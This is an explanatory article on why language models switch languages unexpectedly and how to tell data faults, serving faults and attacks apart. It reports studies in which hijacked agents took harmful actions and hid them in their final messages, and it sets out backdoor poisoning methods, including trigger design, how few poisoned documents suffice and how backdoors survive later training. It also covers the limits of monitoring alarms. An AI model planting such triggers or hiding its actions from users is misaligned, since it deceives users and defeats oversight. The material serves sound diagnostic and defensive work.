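The one prompt Anthropic published from this case is a message of fewer than 50 words from someone in acute distress. Its only obvious hint of Russia is the thirteenth word, "vodka". The tool's description at the sixth word already included the phrase "opens with Russian", and its description at the tenth included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". An activation depends only on the text up to that word, so "vodka" cannot have prompted either description.

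A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, gave a consistent result. It breaks an activation down into features, which are components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature that makes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely also became active at the sixth word.

The investigators then examined five transcripts, one for each language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In all five, the name of the reply's language appeared repeatedly long before the reply began, while the names of other foreign languages almost never appeared. If the language named in each transcript's descriptions had been picked at random from the five, the chance of five matches would have been 1 in 3,125.

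They also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the Russian example, and the model still replied in Russian. This test does not depend on the autoencoder. It shows that the model could switch to Russian without the most obvious cue, though the rest of the wording may have contained others.

### Translated prompts with untranslated replies

The early and persistent references to a hidden native language led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for fine-tuning but left the replies untranslated. They later found training data matching this suspicion. They do not say how many such examples there were or how the mistake happened.

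To see why these examples would teach a model to guess, suppose a made-up dataset has a million English prompts. In 1% of them, the prompt was translated into English but the reply was left in the original language, with equal numbers from five languages. A certain awkward phrasing appears in half of the prompts translated from Russian, but in only 0.05% of the other prompts.

| Type of example | Number | Number with the awkward phrasing |
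|---|---|---|
| English prompt, English reply | 990,000 | 495 |
| Prompt translated from Russian, Russian reply | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompt translated from another language, reply in that language | 8,000 | 4 |

Only 0.2% of all the replies are in Russian, but about 67% of those that follow the awkward phrasing are. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. If the first token reveals the reply's language, a model that doesn't use the phrasing as a cue gets a penalty of at least 6.2 on each Russian reply. Using the cue can reduce this to about 0.4. Fine-tuning therefore strongly pushes the model to detect signs of the original language, and a native English speaker who happens to use similar phrasing may then get a reply in Russian.

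Machine-translated text contains signs that can reveal it was translated and from which language. Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, trained a simple classifier on short character sequences to identify English text as untranslated or as translated from one of nine languages. For texts of more than 1,000 words, it was right over 99% of the time. For texts of 5 to 50 words, it was right 34% of the time with Google's translations and 44% with Microsoft's, compared with 10% for random guessing. Translation software has improved since, but in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier still recognised machine-translated English as translated 90% of the time.

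Language models can also recognise a writer's native language without special training. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence naming a possible native language before an English learner's essay and measured the probability a Llama model then assigned to the essay. They did this for each of nine languages and chose the one that gave the highest probability. With names, places and non-English words masked, the larger model identified the native language correctly for 96.0% of the essays in one collection and 92.0% in another. The second collection was not public when Meta released the model, so memorised essays cannot explain that result.

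A model may therefore guess a user's native language and still work correctly, as long as it answers in English. Faulty pairs would teach it to answer in the language it guessed.

*CC-Tuning* (2025) provides some independent support. It tested SDRRL, an earlier training method whose examples often paired a prompt in one language with a reply in another. Models trained with SDRRL frequently replied in the wrong language, which was not a significant problem with the other methods tested. SDRRL also differs from those methods in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed-language pairs either.

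### How far to trust the explanation

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history may name a source that the text never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

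An autoencoder can score well on rebuilding even when its descriptions are false. The post describes a small autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that was trained on deliberately false summaries. It scored 0.68, nearly matching the 0.70 of a normally trained version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This is possibly because its descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps a great deal with rebuilding.

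Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation but be wrong about what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the rebuilding worked, not that the descriptions were good.

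The language evidence is stronger than a typical claim from such a tool. It concerns a broad theme that the descriptions repeated across many tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims are more often true. Nobody had asked the verbalizer about language, so a leading question could not have suggested "Russian". But the verbalizer is a copy of an early Opus 4.6. If that copy had learned from the same faulty pairs, it might also have inferred a Russian speaker too readily from ordinary English. The sparse autoencoder agreed with the verbalizer, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, at least for the Russian example.

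Five transcripts are a small sample, and the investigators chose them because the model had switched languages. The published comparison does not include similar prompts that received English replies, so it is hard to know how often the model represented the user's native language as something other than English but still answered in English.

Finding the faulty data is good evidence because the investigators had predicted an unusual kind of mistake before they found it. Their paper says the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and says the data caused the switching. Neither reports a retraining test, the most direct way to establish this, which would train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on the same data with the mismatched replies translated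 into English. If only the first copy switched languages, the faulty pairs would be the cause.

Developers can look for this mistake without an autoencoder by running a language identifier on the prompt and reply of every training example. They can then review the pairs that differ, after setting aside translation requests, language lessons and prompts that ask for another language. For replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean or Arabic, checking the script is enough. The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to search for, but it takes a lot of compute. It generates up to 500 tokens for each activation, and training one for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models, and outsiders can try them online.

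### Telling a data fault from a software fault

The Opus 4.6 replies looked very different from the stray Thai and Chinese characters that Anthropic traced to a serving fault in 2025. The table shows what to expect from each kind of fault. The training data column is based largely on the Opus 4.6 case and on how models learn, because few other cases are public.

| | Faulty training data | Serving fault |
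|---|---|---|
| Foreign text | A fluent reply in one language | Often isolated characters or words |
| Choice of language | Fits a guess about the user | Usually unrelated to the user |
| Same prompt, repeated | Switches again at a similar rate | Often returns to normal |
| Same weights on other software | Still switches | Usually returns to normal |
| Small changes to the prompt's wording | Can change the reply's language | Usually have little effect |

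Repeatability is more useful than fluency for telling faulty weights from a serving fault, since the Codex bug also produced fluent Korean. But one retry is not enough to tell them apart. A serving fault that affects every machine can also be repeatable, and a model with faulty weights may not switch every time, because sampling can still select an English opening.

### Changing one cue at a time

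Someone without access to the model's internals can still test whether hidden cues affect the language of its replies:

1. Start a new conversation with memory and personal instructions turned off, since either could reveal the user's language. On a chatbot app, the operator's hidden instructions may still contain the user's location.
2. Run the original prompt about 25 times and count the foreign-language replies.
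3. Change one possible cue, such as a name, a place, a food or an unusual phrase, and keep everything else the same.
4. Run each new version the same number of times, with the same model and settings.
5. Remove all the suspected cues together, because any one of several might be enough to cause the switch.

Suppose a user asks, "My grandmother gave me pickled mushrooms from dacha. How long they can stand in fridge?" and gets an answer in Russian. "Dacha" is a Russian word for a country house, and both the word order and the missing articles are common in English written by Russian speakers. The results below are invented to show how to read such a test.

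| Version of the prompt | Russian replies out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Original | 15 |
| "Dacha" becomes "cottage" | 14 |
| Natural English grammar, "dacha" kept | 3 |
| Both changes | 0 |

Here the grammar matters much more than the Russian word. Twenty-five runs of each version would detect a fall from 60% to 20% about 80% of the time, but detecting smaller effects would take more runs.

Obvious cues are worth testing first. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often guess a writer's native language from names, places and cultural stereotypes, and that misleading hints easily change the guess. Telling a model to ignore these cues did not work reliably, so such an instruction is no substitute for removing them.

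A more demanding test uses questions written in Russian, Korean and Spanish and machine-translated into English, with names and places removed, alongside similar questions by native English speakers. If the model tends to answer each translated question in its original language but answers the native speakers in English, traces of the original language are very probably affecting its choice.

Even a clear result would not show how the model learned to switch languages. The cause could be mispaired translations, human feedback that favoured replies in a user's native language, or deliberately poisoned data. Distinguishing between these requires access to the training data.

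## Checking for an attacker

Poisoned training data can cause the same kind of repeatable language switch as an accidental data fault. Poisoning is one of several ways to attack a model, and the likely effect on the model's output language depends on what the attacker controls.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Likely effect on the output language |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Some of the training data | A switch if the attacker planted one, otherwise none |
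| Prompt injection | Something the model reads, such as a web page or email | Usually none, unless the injected text is foreign or asks for another language |
| Adversarial string | A string, often meaningless to people, that software has tuned to make a model misbehave | Hard to predict |
| Activation editing | The running model's internal state | A switch, garbled text or no visible change |

Researchers know most about switches from backdoors, because they have planted many of them on purpose.

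### A switch planted in training

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They took a copy saved halfway through pretraining and continued training it on ordinary text mixed with poisoned examples, in which an English passage continued in German after the trigger.

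They used three measures to test the result:

| Measure | What the prompt contains | What the measure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | No trigger | Outputs that do not switch |
| Attack success rate | The trigger | Outputs that switch to German |
| Near-trigger accuracy | A phrase that resembles the trigger | Outputs that do not switch |

An attacker wants 100% on all three measures. The success rate means little by itself, since a model that always wrote in German would also score 100%.

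Poisoning did not reduce Pythia's clean accuracy, and it changed the model's scores on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so the model sometimes switched languages after the wrong phrase, but this accuracy recovered quickly with more training on clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that this recovery favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because it makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

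A backdoored model with high clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy rarely switches languages unless the trigger is present. So if a model switches on many unrelated prompts, such a precise backdoor is an unlikely cause.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, and models trained on equal numbers of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often. At 1%, a model has to be trained on five times as much text as at 5% to reach the same number of poisoned examples, but the extra clean text made little difference.

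The one exception was that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model also needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

Copies of Pythia saved early, halfway and late in pretraining all switched languages reliably after training on four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, about 4,100 in total. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 50 to 90 poisoned examples made it answer in German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

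In their largest experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. At every size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200.

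The gibberish in the training documents consisted of random tokens from a multilingual vocabulary, so such a backdoor could output fragments of many languages. A user could easily mistake this for a serving fault like the one behind ChatGPT's nonsense in 2024. Running the same weights and prompt on software known to work would help tell the two apart, because a backdoor would produce gibberish there too.

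The number of documents needed varies with the planted behaviour and the type of training, so 250 is not a general threshold. Planted switches can also work in models trained on trillions of tokens. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately included 25,600 poisoned examples for each of two triggers, one for French and one for German, in the training data for a family of English and French models. Each model saw every example once. The triggers worked 89.6% to 99.3% of the time, with the lowest rates in the smallest model.

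### Whether later training removes the switch

Training on clean text slowly weakens a planted language switch. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. How fast it fell also depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, but three versions were too few to show a pattern.

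A short period of clean training may have no effect on a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight different backdoors, including switches to French and German, in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, using about 500 poisoned examples for each. The backdoors still worked after twenty steps of clean training, but teaching Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one.

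The two switches may have weakened together because they use some of the same parts of the network. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. They listed the ten heads that mattered most when a trigger caused a switch in Gaperon, and the ten that mattered most when earlier foreign text led the model to continue in that language. The lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. Signs of ordinary language processing inside a model therefore don't rule out a backdoor.

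More targeted training works better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the planted switch almost disappeared. The examples in this simplified version of safety training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have less reason to choose them.

Some planted behaviours may never work in the finished model. The pretraining data for *Apertus* (2025), another open model, included a very small number of harmless poisoned examples, added to test whether their effects would survive later training. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that one set, meant to cause replies in German, contained 50 conversations, repeated twice. In their early tests, the trigger did not work reliably, possibly because there were so few examples.

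Souly and colleagues chose a language switch mainly because it is easy to measure. A program can detect German in the output, and the result does not depend much on how capable the model is. They could not measure a backdoor for harmful answers this way during pretraining, because a model without safety training continues harmful text with or without a backdoor. Their experiments show that an attacker could plant a language switch, but not how often real attackers do. They also did not show a pretraining attack that survives realistic safety training.

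### Prompt injection and adversarial strings

No one appears to have published how often prompt injection or adversarial strings cause unintended language switches in models from 2025 or 2026. The large studies of these attacks measure other things.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models were working as agents, which can use tools such as email or edit code. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final message hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers knew more about each task than a real attacker usually would, so real rates may be lower. The scoring did not consider which language the agents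 used.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested attempts in Indian languages to persuade models to answer harmful questions, includes a closer case: a model replied to a Punjabi prompt in Telugu. The paper attributes the switch to uneven multilingual training rather than the attack, and doesn't report how often such replies occurred.

*IndicSafeEval* also found that instructing the model to reply in English, whatever the language of the question, raised the average success rate of attacks from 68.89% to 82.22%. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose the output language. If someone hid such an instruction in a document, a user writing in another language would see the model switch to English for no apparent reason.

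Foreign text in the input is a different signal from an unprompted switch in the output. An attacker can write an injection in Chinese and still get the model to reply in English. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers translated successful English injections into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, and 74% of them became less effective. Some of the weaker injections became more effective, most of all in Chinese. One of the researchers' automated methods could produce attack strings with tokens from any language. A security team might therefore check a model's input for unexpected foreign text, even when all its output is in the right language.

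Most foreign text in a web page or email is harmless. Harmless text can also cause a switch, as the irrelevant Hindi sentence did in Marwah and colleagues' experiment.

### Editing activations

Changing a model's activations can change the language it writes in. When Antoun and colleagues turned on one internal feature in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, it continued up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, with no trigger present. German was much harder to produce this way, probably because it made up less than 1% of the training data. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that similar edits can control the output language without changing the weights, but that strong or badly placed ones can alter the meaning, cause formatting errors or make the text break down completely. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers a possible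 explanation for these switches. It reports separate English and Chinese regions among a model's activations, and moving an activation from one region to the other changed the language of the next token.

These researchers changed the language on purpose. Evidence of accidental switches is thinner:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits that remove language-specific information to improve mathematical reasoning. It warns that they can also pull the answer towards English or Chinese, but this is a known risk of one technique, not a general rate.
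- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that editing activations to change one behaviour often changed others.
- In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), such edits reduced the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88 when researchers used prompts instead. This measures muddled writing, which need not include a foreign word.

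An attacker needs control of the running model to edit its activations, but an operator can edit them legitimately to adjust a chatbot's tone or behaviour. Anyone who suspects this kind of tampering should first ask the operator whether it uses activation editing. If it does, the language switch could be a side effect of a legitimate change.

### Why a competent attacker would avoid a switch

Most attackers benefit from staying hidden. Someone who wants an agent to forward private emails gains nothing from a Korean sentence in the reply, which might prompt the user to check what the agent has done. A language switch wouldn't help many backdoor attacks either. Souly and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, which doesn't require changing the language. The main exception is an attacker who wants to make the model useless or embarrass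 its developer.

This argument holds only if attackers are skilled enough to avoid visible side effects, and many are not. In April 2026, Google said it had searched a public archive of web pages for real prompt injections. According to SecurityWeek, Google found that malicious attempts had increased in recent months but were still relatively unsophisticated.

Even attackers who try to hide often fail. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had to conceal their attacks, but only about 24% to 53% of the harmful actions, depending on the model, came with a final message that met the competition's criteria. Some scenarios had criteria beyond concealment, so the other messages may not have contained anything a user would notice, and there are no figures on how many contained a language switch. An imprecise backdoor could also be exposed if a phrase similar to its trigger activates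 it.

None of these studies describes a real attack discovered through a language switch. Google's team found injections by searching web pages for them, and many of its first results were false alarms from articles about prompt injection. The best-documented unprompted switches, in Claude and Codex, came from accidental faults. An attack could still have caused a switch that nobody investigated or reported.

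### Removing untrusted inputs

Although a language switch is weak evidence of an attack, someone with the full record of the conversation can test for one. The tests should run on a copy of the system with no access to real accounts, files or payments, because repeating the prompt could repeat a harmful action.

The first step is to list everything in the context that an outsider could have written, such as web pages, emails, shared files, tool results and saved memories. The investigator then removes one item at a time and runs each version repeatedly. Suppose an agent summarises an English email, a Spanish web page and an English spreadsheet, and its report switches to Spanish. These invented results show how to read the test:

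| Version of the context | Reports with a switch, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Email removed | 19 |
| Spreadsheet removed | 21 |
| Web page removed | 1 |
| Web page replaced with a harmless Spanish page of similar length | 18 |

The fourth row shows that the web page affects the switching, but it does not show an attack. In the last row, an unrelated Spanish page has nearly the same effect, so the page's language is probably responsible. If the unrelated page had caused only one switch, the likely cause would be something specific to the original page. In that case, the investigator should read the original page exactly as the model received it, including any text a browser would hide.

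If removing single items changes nothing, the investigator should remove them all and then restore them one at a time.

One failed attempt to reproduce the switch does not rule out an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, there is a 3% chance that five attempts will all fail.

Telling the model to answer in English is a poor test because it may hide the switch and leave an injected instruction in place. It is also an unreliable remedy, since *OLA* found that explicit rules about the reply's language helped some models but not others.

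### Looking for a trigger

If the model still switches languages after the investigator removes all untrusted inputs, the cause may be in the user's own prompt. The investigator can cut the prompt in half, keep the half that still causes the switch, and repeat. Eight cuts reduce a 1,000-word prompt to about four words. If neither half causes the switch, the cut may have split the phrase responsible, or the switch may require two distant parts of the prompt.

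Adding the remaining phrase to 25 unrelated prompts shows whether it also causes a language switch there. A backdoor trigger like Gaperon's should cause one in nearly all of them. The effect of an ordinary cue, such as a Russian place name, is more likely to depend on the rest of the prompt.

Near-variants show how specific the response is, but they need careful choice. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, altered the three-word French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model:

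| Version of the trigger | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% |
| Four other word orders | 96.2% to 96.6% |
| Words in reverse order | 69.8% |
| Pieces of the words scrambled | 12% |

The last row uses a slightly different measure, the share of prompts after which the model favoured French words over English ones, which was 98% for the original trigger. An investigator who only rearranged the words could wrongly conclude that the exact phrase did not matter. Lasnier and colleagues used better controls, making ten fake Latin triggers for each real one and matching it word by word in number of tokens.

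If the suspected phrase causes a switch in 24 of 25 prompts and similar phrases cause almost none, the model has very probably learned a response to that phrase. The cause may be accidental, since a line that appears on thousands of web pages just before a German translation could teach the same association. Finding the phrase in the training data would help identify an attack, especially if it appears in unrelated documents from a single source and each one changes to German for no reason.

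Scanning the model's activations for signs of a foreign language cannot replace these tests. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise French in each layer of the network. After the trigger, the classifiers labelled the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, then as French at the very end. The trigger's signal was present throughout, but in a form that the classifiers could not recognise. Antoun and colleagues found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew what the trigger was.

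### Checking whether actions changed

An unexpected change in what an agent did is much stronger evidence of an attack than a change of language. Dziemian and colleagues' competition scored the two parts of most attacks separately. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged its final message. An investigator can make a similar comparison, using the action log instead of the agent's own account:

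1. List every action in the original run, including messages sent, files opened or changed, commands run and purchases made.
2. Compare the list with what the user asked for.
3. Run the task again without the suspicious input and see which actions disappear.
4. For a chatbot without tools, compare the links, recommendations and program code in its answers.

Suppose the agent with the Spanish web page also sent the spreadsheet to an unknown address, but only when the original page was present. The page would then be the likely source of an attack, even if a harmless Spanish page also made the report switch languages, because the language switch and the transfer could have separate causes.

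If the agent's actions match the user's request and only the language changed, an attack is less likely. It is still possible, because the agent may have ignored an injected instruction this time, or the attacker may have wanted only to change the wording of the answer. If the agent took an unauthorised action, the operator should disconnect it from its accounts and save the logs before trying to explain the switch.

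## Using language switches as a cheap alarm

The checks so far all begin after someone happens to notice a switch. An operator can also use software to search all of a model's output for switches, since checking which script the text is in takes almost no compute. Reviewers could use the results to find individual conversations to examine, or to track how the rate of switching changes across a whole service. This kind of alarm is nearly useless for finding a rare attack, but it can be very good at revealing a fault that affects many conversations.

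### Judging one conversation

In an invented example, a service handles a million sessions and attackers hijack ten of them. The model switches languages in two of the hijacked sessions, and in 0.25% of the others for ordinary reasons.

| | Sessions | With a switch | Without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Not hijacked | 999,990 | about 2,500 | about 997,490 |

A switch is 80 times as likely in a hijacked session as in any other (20% versus 0.25%). But only 2 of the roughly 2,502 alarms, or about 0.08%, come from hijacked sessions. The alarm also misses eight of the ten attacks. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes more than 200 hours.

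Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds after a switch = odds before × (chance of a switch if hijacked / chance of a switch if not)

The odds of hijacking are about 1 to 100,000 before a language switch is observed, and multiplying them by 80 gives 1 to 1,250. For hijacking to be as likely as not, the multiplier would have to be about 100,000. Ordinary switches would then have to occur in only two sessions per million, and a benchmark of a few thousand prompts is too small to measure a rate that low.

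A ratio of 80 is probably too high, since most attackers have reason to avoid switching languages, and nobody has published how often hijacked models do it. If hijacked sessions switch no more often than others, the ratio is 1 and a switch is no evidence of an attack.

The alarm works better for serving faults because they can affect far more sessions. Suppose a fault affects 5,000 of the million sessions and a fifth of those contain a switch. The ratio is still 80, but the fault now accounts for about 1,000 of 3,490 alarms, or 29%.

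A switch can also add to other evidence. Suppose half of hijacked agents send data to an address the user has never used before, and 0.1% of other agents do so. That sign alone raises the chance of a hijacking to about 0.5%, and a switch in the same session raises it to about 29%. This calculation assumes that ordinary sessions don't produce both signs for the same reason, as they might when a user asks an agent to order from a Spanish shop. Only about one of the ten hijacked sessions would show both signs.

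### Watching the rate

At 40,000 sessions an hour, a normal rate of 0.25% produces an average of 100 switches an hour. If the switches are independent, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 10. An hour with 160 switches is six standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 50 million hours.

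A fairly small fault could cause this increase. If a fifth of the affected sessions contain a switch, 300 affected sessions, or 0.75% of the hour's traffic, would add 60 switches. Detecting the increase doesn't require knowing which of the 160 switches came from the fault.

Smaller increases take longer to detect. An hourly count of 120 is only two standard deviations above normal, and chance produces a count at least that high in about 3% of hours. But if the average stays at 120 for a whole day, the total is 2,880 instead of 2,400, which is almost ten standard deviations above normal. Checking daily totals as well as hourly ones helps an operator detect these smaller increases.

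Rare attacks remain invisible. Ten hijackings per million sessions add two switches every 25 hours to the normal 2,500.

### Why six standard deviations may be weak evidence

The square-root rule assumes that one switch does not make another more likely and that the expected rate stays the same. In real services, both assumptions are often false.

One event can produce several switches, for instance when a user keeps retrying a prompt that causes them. If switches always came in groups of four, the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 10, and 160 would be only three standard deviations above the mean. Counting each user at most once per hour removes most of this effect.

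The mix of users can also change. In this invented example, a company advertises its chatbot in South Korea:

| Language | Chance of a switch | Sessions before | Switches before | Sessions after | Switches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1% | 36,000 | 36 | 36,000 | 36 |
| Korean | 1.6% | 4,000 | 64 | 7,750 | 124 |
| Total | | 40,000 | 100 | 43,750 | 160 |

The count reaches 160 although nothing is wrong with the model and the rate for each language has stayed the same. Dividing by the total number of sessions does not solve the problem, because the overall rate still rises from 0.25% to 0.37%. The operator has to calculate a separate rate for each language.

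A new model version can also change the normal rate of language switching, as happened between two versions of DeepSeek-v3. An alarm set for the old version might then sound constantly if the new one switches more often, or miss a real fault if it switches less.

These causes add to the variation from chance. If the expected count varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 30, the total variance is 100 + 30² = 1,000. The standard deviation is then about 32, so a count of 160 is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Operators should therefore estimate normal variation from their own records, preferably from the same hour in previous weeks.

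Comparing two software releases at the same time avoids much of this trouble. If the operator assigns users to them at random, a new advertising campaign or a public holiday affects both groups equally. The comparison still needs enough traffic. With 5% of sessions on the new release, the operator would expect five switches an hour, and chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3% of hours. But over a day, a doubling would mean about 240 switches instead of 120, which would be hard to miss.

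### Baselines and thresholds

Answers and reasoning traces need separate baselines. More than three-quarters of QwQ-32B-Preview's traces for Chinese mathematics problems contained a switch, so an alarm triggered by any switch would go off on most of them. For such traces, tracking the number of switches per thousand tokens makes more sense, as does looking for a language the model rarely uses, such as Thai.

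Each language and model version should also have its own baseline, because the alarm is most sensitive where switches are normally rare. Suppose a fault adds 20 switches an hour. If English prompts normally produce four an hour, the increase is ten standard deviations. If prompts in another language normally produce 640, it is less than one.

The script check should come first and the language identifier second, as when confirming a single switch. The script check should ignore any script that already appears in the prompt, the operator's instructions or the documents the model read. The identifier makes more mistakes than the script check. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 40,000 sessions each hour, it would add 400 false alarms to the 100 real switches. An increase of 60 switches would then be only 2.7 standard deviations. Keeping separate counts for the two checks prevents errors in one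 from hiding a change in the other.

Separate baselines create more chances for a false alarm. With 50 languages, two kinds of text and hourly checks, a service makes 2,400 comparisons a day. If the counts are large and independent, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | About three a day |
| 4 standard deviations | About one every two weeks |
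| 5 standard deviations | About one every four years |

These figures do not apply to languages with few users. If a language normally has one switch every two hours, three switches in one hour is 3.5 standard deviations above the average. A deviation that large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 hours if the counts were large, but with counts this small it occurs about once in 70 hours. For these languages, the operator should use exact Poisson probabilities or combine several days of data.

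### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm about one conversation should have mild consequences. Software can save the full record and compare an agent's actions with the user's request. It could also ask the user to confirm a payment or another action that is hard to undo. Under the first set of invented numbers, warning the user of an attack would be wrong about 1,250 times for each time it was right. Quietly replacing the answer would be worse if the software discarded the original, because engineers would lose evidence of a possible fault.

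A high rate of language switches across the service justifies a stronger response. The operator can pause any new release, then group the switches and roll back a suspected change, as it would for any serving fault.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These do a similar job before a release reaches everyone, but Anthropic has not published their thresholds or accuracy. Such tests can miss a fault that appears only under heavy load, so they do not replace continuous monitoring.

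Counting unexpected characters in each release's output might also have helped Anthropic's engineers connect users' complaints to particular software changes, though only for faults that produce such characters. The company still asks users to describe odd behaviour because automatic checks are not enough.

While training ZAYA1-8B, Washbourne and colleagues at Zyphra used an alarm that takes little compute. They tracked the share of rare tokens, defined as those with ID numbers in the top 10% of the vocabulary's range. They report that a rise in this share often comes before other signs of failure. This is encouraging for alarms based on foreign characters, which often have high ID numbers too, but the team doesn't say how often the rise came first or how many rises were false alarms.

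Guardrail tools, which screen a model's input and output, can check the language of an answer. There appear to be no public figures on how accurately such a check detects faults or attacks. The closest published results are for the Language Confusion Gate, which Zhang and colleagues built to prevent switches rather than report them. It wrongly ruled out natural English in about 13% of cases, which would become false alarms if an operator used it as a detector.

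### Token probabilities, perplexity and probes

Other signals detect different problems, and some need access that only the operator has.

| Signal | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script check | Stray characters | Switches within one script |
| Language identifier | Whole lines in another language | Single words |
| Token probability | Unlucky draws | Wrong-language tokens that rank first |
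| Perplexity | Long stretches of gibberish | Single characters and fluent foreign text |
| Compressibility | Repetitive loops | Switches without repetition |
| Internal probe | Patterns it learned to recognise | Patterns absent from its training |
| Action log | Unauthorised actions | Faults that affect only the wording |

The wrong-language token is often the model's first choice, as it was at more than half of Qwen3-8B's confusion points. An alarm for improbable tokens would usually miss such a token, but a search for foreign characters would find it immediately.

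A probability check can also miss a serving fault, because the server's log shows the inflated probability. Rescoring every answer on a reference implementation would reveal the error, but it would take much more compute than checking which writing system each answer uses.

Perplexity summarises the probabilities of all the tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each one. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, replacing a near-certain token with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. Fluent Korean may not raise it much either, because each Korean word makes the next one more predictable. Perplexity is more useful for detecting long stretches of incoherent text.

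Washbourne and colleagues detect repetition by checking how well the text compresses. They divide each response into chunks, compress each one using recent text as a reference, and flag the response if any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size. This catches a model that repeats a sentence in any language, but not a single switch into Korean.

An internal probe, such as the Language Confusion Gate, can look for a foreign language in the model's activations before any foreign text appears. But a probe may need retraining for each model version, and it can fail on unfamiliar patterns, as the French classifiers did with Gaperon's planted switch.

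The action log remains the better source for finding hijacked agents. A language alarm is more useful for detecting faults in the model's text, and it doesn't need access to the weights or the user's accounts.

### Swearing as a sign of failure

Swearing is another surface sign that readers might take for trouble. In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, examined 2,655 runs of a model from Thinking Machines (*Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Each run was one attempt at a task from one of 13 benchmarks. The model used the strongest swear word on the company's list in 50 runs, and it failed 46 of the 48 that were graded.

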